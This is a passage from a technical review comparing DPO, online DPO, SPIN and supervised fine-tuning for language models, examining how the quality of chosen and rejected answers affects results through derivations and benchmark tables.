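At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. The average of $g(y_l)$ over the policy's own samples is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, as in the theorem of Swamy and colleagues about SPIN. The first step is therefore, on average, $\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]$, which is exactly a supervised step scaled by $\beta/2$. Each pair still pushes its rejected answer down, but these pushes average to zero over many samples and add only noise.

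After the first step the weights differ between pairs, and the pushes no longer cancel. Pan and colleagues replace $\sigma(-m)$ with the straight line $\frac12-\frac{m}{4}$, which is accurate near zero. Multiplying out gives

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]-\frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[m\,g(y_w)]-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

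The KL term appears because DPO pushes harder on samples whose probability has risen since training began, which holds the policy near the reference model. Pan and colleagues fold the middle term into the strength of the supervised one. Their Theorem 4.5 then describes DPO in this setting as approximately minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

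The middle term deserves more attention than Pan and colleagues give it. Implicit rewards contain a factor of beta, so the term is of the same order as the KL term that they keep. It also varies from answer to answer, and weakens the pull towards chosen answers that have already gained a lot of probability. Pan and colleagues expect the correction to strengthen the supervised term, but the average margin must be positive whenever the average loss is below its starting value of $\log 2$, which suggests that the correction weakens it.

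The straight line also fails badly once margins are large.

| Margin | True weight, $\sigma(-m)$ | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.750 |

At a margin of 5, DPO has almost stopped updating on the pair, while the approximation would train the model away from the chosen answer. With beta at 0.1 and answers of 300 tokens, a margin of 5 is reached if each token of the chosen answer becomes about 9% more likely and each token of the rejected answer about 8% less likely. A small beta doesn't guarantee small margins, because it also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

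One can check the conclusion without the straight line. If training settles down, the policy must be the optimum for rejected answers that it writes itself. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_l$ in the formula for the optimum, and solving, gives

$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

With beta at 0.1, the exponents are 0.91 and 0.09, so the online policy converges very close to the chosen distribution. In the example with a 60–40 split, the better answer ends with probability 0.59. Offline DPO with the same loss, beta and chosen answers raises that probability to 0.98. Lowering beta brings the online policy closer to the chosen distribution but makes the offline policy overshoot it further.

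This happens because the online rejected answers change with the policy. As the policy writes the better answer more often, that answer is also rejected more often, and the updates that raise and lower its probability balance. In this setting the chosen answers do impose the ceiling that Pan and colleagues describe, and in their experiment online DPO and supervised training scored nearly the same. The result doesn't carry over to standard DPO, because its rejected answers are fixed.

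### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear advantage over supervised training for SPIN, a method that uses almost the same data. SPIN pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers, so it needs no preference labels. It minimises DPO's loss in rounds, using the model from the start of each round as the reference model. The model trained in one round writes the rejected answers for the next.

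The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through one epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k, a dataset of conversations generated by OpenAI models. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.14 |
| SFT on the same dataset, 1 more epoch | 57.23 |
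| SPIN, 1 round | 60.80 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 62.12 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 62.97 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 61.31 |

More than three quarters of SPIN's gain came from two benchmarks. The score on school maths problems rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell slightly. The supervised baseline had no rejected answers, but it also differed from SPIN in having no reference model and using the whole dataset.

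Still, a gap of several points is hard to square with the idea that DPO on such data is just supervised training. The likely explanation is timing. Theorem 4.5 needs new rejected answers at every step, but SPIN replaces them only once a round. The first step of a round is a supervised step on average, and after that the rejected answers are out of date and their pushes stop cancelling. Chen and colleagues prove that a full round of training would take the model $p_t$ to

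$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\;p_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. This is the optimum of Pan and colleagues with $p_t$ as both the reference model and the source of rejected answers. With beta at 0.1, which SPIN used in most rounds, the target lies well beyond the data.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the dataset's distribution is a resting point for SPIN, and they acknowledge that it limits how good the model can become. Reaching it is another matter. Let $D$ be the log-odds between two answers in the data and $L_t$ the log-odds in the model. The formula for one round then becomes

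$$L_{t+1}-D=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\,(L_t-D)$$

With beta at 0.1, each round trained to convergence would overshoot the data and land nine times as far away on the other side. Repeated rounds approach the data only if beta is above one half. Chen and colleagues trained for only two epochs a round at a low learning rate, which presumably stopped the model long before convergence. They also raised beta to 5 in the last round, which would shrink the distance by a fifth at convergence.

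Later work found SPIN unstable too. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes the instability to an objective under which any policy can become optimal. *SPACE* (2025) replaces SPIN's loss with one based on noise contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing real samples from artificial ones. It proves that training then converges stably to the optimal distribution.

### Supervised training as reward learning

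Another 2025 argument connects the two methods from the opposite side, by treating supervised training as a way of learning a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a policy that should match the training answers while staying close to the reference model:

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_f$ can be any of a family of measures of the difference between distributions. They rewrite this as a search over reward functions $r$, each with its own best policy $\pi_r$, as in the derivation of DPO. For a measure called total variation, and for whole answers rather than tokens, the search becomes

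$$\min_r\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]+\beta\log Z_r(x)\Big\}$$

where $Z_r$ is the total that makes the probabilities of $\pi_r$ sum to one. DPO's equation for the reward gives $r-\beta\log Z_r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the expression in braces equals

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model's part is a constant, which leaves the ordinary supervised loss.

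Wang and colleagues point out that the KL penalty has dropped out of the gradient. This happens because their derivation doesn't restrict rewards to between −½ and ½, the range in which their formula for total variation is valid. If rewards can take any value, the search forces the policy to match the data exactly, so a penalty for leaving the reference model cannot affect the result.

They suggest compensating with a lower learning rate during SFT. For Mistral-7B, cutting it from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$ raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.7% to 6.7% after SFT, and from 15.6% to 21.5% after DPO. For Llama-3-8B, a smaller cut raised the win rate after DPO from 17.3% to 19.4%. Two other choices of $D_f$, which keep a restraint in the loss, gave lower scores after SFT but higher ones after DPO. However, a gentler SFT stage could help DPO for reasons unrelated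 to rewards.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea in *UFT*. They gave every training answer the highest possible reward and trained the implicit reward to match it. They also gave what they call a heuristic proof that this can replace SFT. When they trained two models with each method on the same data, UFT's average scores on two groups of benchmarks ranged from 0.17 points below SFT's to 1.08 points above.

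The equivalence is no evidence that the implicit reward reflects what people want, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, including a policy trained on terrible answers. *GFT* (2026) gives an even simpler equivalence, in which SFT is reinforcement learning with each sample's update divided by its probability and a reward of 1 for reproducing the training answer exactly and 0 for anything else, whether an excellent paraphrase or nonsense.

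A supervised model's implicit reward can still contain useful information. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extracted token-level rewards from SFT models and used them for further reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently followed instructions better than the original ones.

But a shared mathematical form doesn't give supervised training and DPO the same reward. At their respective optima, and up to a constant, the implicit rewards are

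$$\hat r_{\text{SFT}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

Suppose two answers each make up 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the reference model's output, but one makes up 50% of the rejected answers and the other 5%. Supervised training gives both a reward of zero. DPO gives the often-rejected answer a reward of −0.5 and the other 1.8.

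## An experiment that varied chosen and rejected answers separately

Since DPO's optimum depends on both answers in a pair, anyone building a dataset has to decide how good each should be. A common method is to sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method with four answers per prompt and another language model as the judge. For safety prompts, the two scores also had to differ by at least one point.

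The recipe is based on the belief that a wider quality gap trains a better model. Sampling more answers widens the gap partly by improving the chosen answer. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 answers is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8. The gap between best and worst grows from 2.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, and half of that growth comes from better chosen answers. When the recipe works, the improvement could therefore come from the wider gap or from the better chosen answers. Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects.

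### The case for a wide gap

One source of the belief is *RS-DPO*, by Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024). They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, scored them with a reward model, and kept every pair whose reward difference exceeded a threshold. They argued that pairing answers of similar quality makes training noisy and may stop it from converging. They also compared simpler ways of choosing pairs, using prompts from HH-RLHF and from WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions.

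| Training | MT-Bench, HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval, HH-RLHF | MT-Bench, WebGPT | AlpacaEval, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Supervised, best answer | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| DPO, best against random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |

On AlpacaEval, best-against-random and best-against-worst pairs performed alike, with differences within the standard error of about 2.6 points. On MT-Bench, random rejected answers did worse both times and left the model slightly below its starting score. Pan and colleagues cite these results as a sign that the rejected answer matters little, because they consider the two kinds of pair to have performed alike. Khaki and colleagues themselves rated best-against-worst pairs more highly. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so neither interpretation is secure.

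Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, gave two reasons to avoid pairs of answers that are close in quality. Judges are more likely to mislabel such pairs, and if the texts are also alike, the updates on the two answers partly cancel. In more than half the pairs in HH-RLHF, the two answers' scores on Gou and Nguyen's reward model differed by less than one point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the lower-scoring answer in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

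The proposed remedy was to run DPO on the wide-gap pairs and then PPO on the prompts from the remaining pairs. On HH-RLHF, this reached an average reward of 2.80, against 1.50 for DPO on all the data. But PPO alone reached 2.51, so the wide gaps may have contributed little.

Newer results also favour wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by the difference in rating, and scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose with the gap. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of reasoning, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs with wide gaps can also select better chosen answers, because on a bounded rating scale a very wide gap is only possible if the chosen answer has a high rating.

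### The case for a narrower one

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the lowest-scoring answer was not the best one to reject. They sampled 200 answers per prompt and selected seven: the highest and lowest scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then ran DPO on four models with each of the 21 possible pairs.

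The best results usually came from choosing an answer two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this scored 48.18% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The usual method gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The score fell much further, to 34.63%, when they kept the same chosen answer but rejected one that was too good, at one standard deviation above the mean.

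For practical use, they recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer. If scores are normally distributed, that answer is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so its exact position probably matters less than avoiding both extremes.

Some researchers go further and recommend small gaps between chosen and rejected answers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with similar implicit rewards, because DPO gives those pairs more weight. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue for better rejected answers. That argument holds only if a large quality gap produces a large implicit-reward margin, because the weight depends on the margin and not directly on quality.

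Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argued in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that the chosen answer should matter more than the rejected one. They reasoned that a model has many good answers to a prompt, so making one of them less likely does little harm, while making a poor answer more likely takes probability away from the good ones. Before each pass over the data, their method drops any pair whose chosen answer scores below a fresh answer from the model. It ignores the quality of the rejected answer, and outperformed ordinary DPO on two datasets.

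### Five tiers of answers

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had trained only with SFT. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations. For each prompt, they gathered answers from several sources, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and picked five to label best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, the average scores from best to worst were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54.

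One series of DPO runs kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. Another kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. Beta was 0.1 throughout, and each result is an average of three runs. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. The last two rows come from separate experiments without fixed rejected answers.

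| Chosen | Rejected | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
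| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best | None (supervised) | – | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Best | Model's own, online | – | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the chosen answer affected the win rate much more than the rejected answer did. Raising the chosen answer from low to best increased the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected answer moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5. The difference is larger after adjusting for the uneven spacing of the tiers. Each point of reward-model score added to the chosen answer raised the win rate by about 2.7 points, while each point taken off the rejected answer raised it by about 0.5.

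These runs also contradict the simplest version of the belief that a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers gives better results. Best-against-high pairs have a much smaller gap than low-against-worst pairs, yet training on them gave a score 7.8 points higher.

Pan and colleagues also say that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected answer changes. That fits Open Assistant 2, where AlpacaEval 2 scores were 19.6, 19.3, 19.2 and 20.9 as the quality of the rejected answer went from high to worst. On UltraFeedback, however, AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval scores all fell at every step as the rejected answer improved and the gap with the chosen answer narrowed. The effect is small, but its direction matches the traditional belief.

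The advantage of better chosen answers also comes mostly from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over the other four, raising the chosen answer from low to best added 2.9 points, and lowering the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.2. On IFEval and GSM8K, changing the rejected answer had the larger effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores depend on an AI judge's preferences, and a reward model defined the quality tiers. If the judge and the reward model tend to rate the same answers highly, better chosen answers would raise this score more than scores on tests with fixed right answers.

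Xiao and colleagues lost more than 13 points by choosing the wrong rejected answer. Their result may differ from this one because the answers came from different sources. An answer one standard deviation above a model's own mean is better than about 84% of what it writes, so in their experiment DPO was making good answers that the model actually gives less likely. Many of the answers in the tier experiment came from other models, and Tülu may rarely have written anything like them.

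### Separating the gap from the chosen answer

In the tier experiment, changing the quality of either answer also changes the gap between them. Pan and colleagues therefore built four more UltraFeedback datasets, combining better or worse chosen answers with wide or narrow gaps. They made two more by pairing the chosen answers from one set with the rejected answers from another.

| Dataset | Average chosen score | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
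|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen answers, better rejected answers | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Better chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen answers, worse rejected answers | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Worse chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Worse chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant, better chosen answers added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. The rejected answers also had to improve to keep the gap constant. Since better rejected answers seem to lower the score slightly, this comparison may understate the benefit of better chosen answers.

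Pan and colleagues also report that widening the gap raised the win rate by 4.6 points among the sets with better chosen answers and by 3.0 points among those with worse ones. The wide-gap sets had better chosen answers too, by 0.58 and 1.44 points of reward-model score respectively, although they describe chosen quality as held constant. Across the narrow-gap sets, each point of chosen quality went with about 2.3 points of win rate. At that rate, the 1.44-point difference would account for 3.4 points, more than the 3.0-point gain that they attribute to the gap.

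The two datasets with swapped rejected answers isolate the effect of a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, because the chosen answers are identical. The wider gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each question is a simple win or loss. Comparing models on the same questions reduces that error, but a difference of about one point could still be due to chance, and Pan and colleagues don't report how much their three runs varied.

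This is good evidence that, over the range tested, a wider gap adds little to AlpacaEval 2 scores once the chosen answers are fixed. It is weaker evidence about very narrow gaps. Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen answers as "effectively setting a knowledge ceiling", but experiments on pairs of weak answers cast doubt on this claim.

### Training without fixed rejected answers

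All of these DPO runs train the model to make rejected answers less likely, so comparing DPO with supervised training gives better evidence of how much that helps. Supervised training on only the best UltraFeedback answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO on pairs of the best and worst answers scored 36.5. Supervised training therefore achieved about 97% of DPO's improvement over the starting model.

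DPO led supervised training more clearly on other benchmarks, by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. Supervised training slightly lowered the MMLU and IFEval scores. With Open Assistant 2 data, DPO's lead on these three benchmarks was smaller, at 0.8 to 2.4 points, and it led by 2.2 on AlpacaEval 2.

DPO's reference model and weight could explain these leads, but the online experiment makes that less likely. Online DPO has the same reference model and weight, yet its results were close to those of supervised training, as the theorem of Pan and colleagues predicts. Online DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons across the two datasets, by less than a point in all but one.

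Offline DPO differed from both in its use of fixed, poor rejected answers. This fits the earlier calculation that fixed rejected answers let DPO move past the distribution of chosen answers. However, supervised training used twice DPO's learning rate, and each method had only one setting, so tuning might change the size of the leads.

### Mixing in the model's own answers

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced some pairs with ones containing the SFT model's own answers. They selected 10% or 20% of the prompts and had the model write eight answers to each. They then paired the best of the eight with the existing chosen answer, and the higher-scoring of the two became the chosen answer and the other the rejected one.

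Replacing 10% of the best-against-low pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% gave similar results. With weaker chosen answers, the reported AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplify the benefit of good chosen answers but cannot make up for bad ones.

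The gain with weaker answers was probably even smaller. The baseline of 25.8 comes from the low-against-worst run, but the average chosen score listed beside it, −4.18, is for the medium tier. Using the medium-against-worst run's score of 26.7 as the baseline would reduce the gain to 1.0.

The larger gain is harder to reconcile with the view that rejected answers matter little. Changing a tenth of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, a bigger change than varying the rejected answers across the full range of tiers produced. The new rejected answers were also probably better than the old ones, so the quality gap in those pairs would usually have shrunk. One explanation is that a rejected answer is more useful when the model is likely to write it, as Tajwar and colleagues' results on fresh samples suggest. However, the procedure also improves some chosen answers, and Pan and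 colleagues don't report how many. In an appendix they write that the datasets share chosen answers, which contradicts the procedure.

### A check with improved chosen answers

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Tülu model and UltraFeedback, and shares two authors with the tier experiment. It starts with a simplified problem in which each answer is a number and the reward falls with its squared distance from a target. In one version, both answers in a pair are ordinary samples from the model, while in the other, one is the best of several samples.

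In this setting, selecting better answers becomes less useful as the model improves. Best-of-several sampling makes the pairs more informative about which way the model should move when its average answer is far from the target. Once the model is centred on the target, these pairs are at most three quarters as informative as ordinary ones.

For the language model, they sampled 16 answers per prompt and replaced the chosen answer whenever a reward model preferred one of the samples, leaving the rejected answers unchanged. They ran DPO on the improved data, then used the resulting model to improve the chosen answers again and ran a second round. To compare two models, they sampled eight answers from each model for every held-out prompt and counted a win for the model whose best answer had the higher reward.

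One round of improvement beat DPO on the original data 52.7% of the time, and two rounds beat it 58.6% of the time. Some of the gain from two rounds comes from the extra training, because the win rate was lower, at 54.1%, against a model that had two rounds of DPO on unchanged data.

These results only weakly support the claim that better chosen answers help. Improving only the chosen answers also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better answers from the effect of a wider gap. The reward model that selected the new answers also determined the winners, which favours a model that has learned that reward model's particular scoring biases.

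Kim and colleagues found no consistent sign on standard benchmarks that the model was exploiting the reward model. But in their own results, IFEval fell from 76.2 to 68.6 after two rounds, GSM8K from 80.5 to 77.0 and MMLU from 64.0 to 61.6. By these measures, chosen answers that scored higher on the reward model produced a worse model.

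## An experiment that trained on pairs of weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the quality gap between two answers, the "delta", even if it can already write something better than either. The paper tested whether a model can gain from answers worse than its own, which should be impossible if the chosen answers set a ceiling, as Pan and colleagues argue. Under the hypothesis, copying the chosen answers hurts the model or at best does nothing, while preference training on the same pairs takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen answers. Where both hold, contrast improves the model in a way that supervised training on the same data cannot.

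### Three small tests

The first test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models. Geng and colleagues removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining model was rated 1091, while the two Llama models they then trained were rated 1103 and 1176. Scores in this test are averages over eight benchmarks.

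| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised, on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO, on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The experiment's lowest learning rate for supervised training was higher than its highest for DPO, so supervised training at a lower rate might have done less damage, though it seems unlikely to have improved the model. The labels were not weak like the answers, because they were based on GPT-4's scores.

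In the second test, quality was the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked to include some.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
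| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

The last two rows are controls. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with no gap had almost no effect, so the increase came from the gap and not from DPO in general. But as in the Min Length task of Tajwar and colleagues, going further in the same direction always counts as better in this task. The model that scored as most improved put nearly every word in bold. Supervised training on nine headings also went well past its examples, which pure imitation should not do, and Geng and colleagues do not explain why.

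The third test used answers closer to ordinary quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the 8B model could already write. This resembles the earlier case in which DPO learns everything from the rejected answers. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. Supervised training on the model's own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, but the drop from reversed pairs makes the result more convincing.

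### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues also used. In the Allen Institute's original recipe for preference training, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring costs about $10,000. They kept the prompts but had one small model write all the chosen answers and the next smaller model in the same family write all the rejected ones. Nobody checked which answer was better. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, producing the data took about 6% as much computation as the original recipe.

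| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The Qwen data's lead of 0.4 over the original data means little because the best Qwen result is the best of five random seeds, although the Tülu team also picked its model that way. It is surprising that the Qwen data matched the original data, because GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data.

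However, Qwen 3B is not weaker than Tülu on every benchmark. Their averages are about the same, but Qwen 3B is better on seven of the 11 benchmarks and much worse on a few others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 could have come from imitating a model that is better at maths. The benchmarks on which Qwen 3B is worse are a fairer test of the hypothesis. On IFEval it scores 64.0, and training on its answers still raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6. On the other three benchmarks where Qwen 3B is worse, Tülu gained between 0.2 and 2.1 points.

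The Qwen 1.5B data give cleaner evidence that preference training can make a model better than the one that wrote its chosen answers. Qwen 1.5B is worse than Tülu on nine of the benchmarks, and Tülu improved on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, Tülu went from 76.0 to 79.8 with chosen answers from a model that scores 66.2. However, over a third of the total gain came from MATH, where Qwen 1.5B is again the stronger model, so that part of the gain is not evidence of this effect. Without MATH, the average improvement is about 1.3 points instead of 2.1.

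The recipe also worked with different labels, a different training objective and a different starting model. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, gave 62.4. When the starting model was OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

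### How large the gap must be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on data from each pair and had GPT-4o score a sample of every model's answers on a five-point scale. Tülu's performance rose with the average gap between the paired models' scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models did worse than expected from its gap, probably because its chosen answers were so much weaker than Tülu's own.

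Two model pairings made Tülu worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own, so DPO suppressed good behaviour. Xiao and colleagues saw something similar when they rejected answers that were well above their model's average.

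To study the chosen answers separately, Geng and colleagues grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen answers and took the best result in each group. With DPO, better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as Tülu's own, after which further improvements added little. Supervised training helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it kept helping more as that model got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model gained more than supervised training on answers from the 72B model.

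Taking the best result from each group favours the larger models, because the 72B model has six possible partners and the 1.5B model has only one. This may overstate the advantage of 3B answers over 1.5B answers. The plateau above 3B is more reliable, because the largest models gained little despite having the most possible partners.

### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression. The student sorts inputs $x$ into two classes and has a parameter vector $\theta_0$. The ideal parameters are $\theta^*$. Inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and $\theta^*$:

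$$\text{accuracy}(\theta)=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(\theta,\theta^*)\big)$$

A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy and a cosine of 0 means guessing. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The better teacher's label $y_c$ is always the chosen one, even when it is wrong, and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ is always the rejected one. The loss is the plain difference of log-probabilities, without DPO's weight or reference model:

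$$\mathcal{L}=-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

For one input, the training step is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. It is zero when the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the step points in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

which is towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive however bad both teachers are, provided that one is better than the other.

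But $v$ also has components in other directions, which come from the teachers' errors. Write $\theta_0^{\perp}$ and $v^{\perp}$ for what remains of the student's parameters (scaled to length one) and of $v$ after removing the part along $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if

$$\kappa=\underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}}-\underbrace{\alpha_0\,\theta_0^{\perp}\cdot v^{\perp}}_{\text{noise}}>0$$

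The useful signal grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The noise does harm when the teachers' errors point in the same direction as the student's and reinforce them, but two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the noise term is small. The rest of the proof shows that training on random batches stays close to this average path if the steps are small and the batches large enough.

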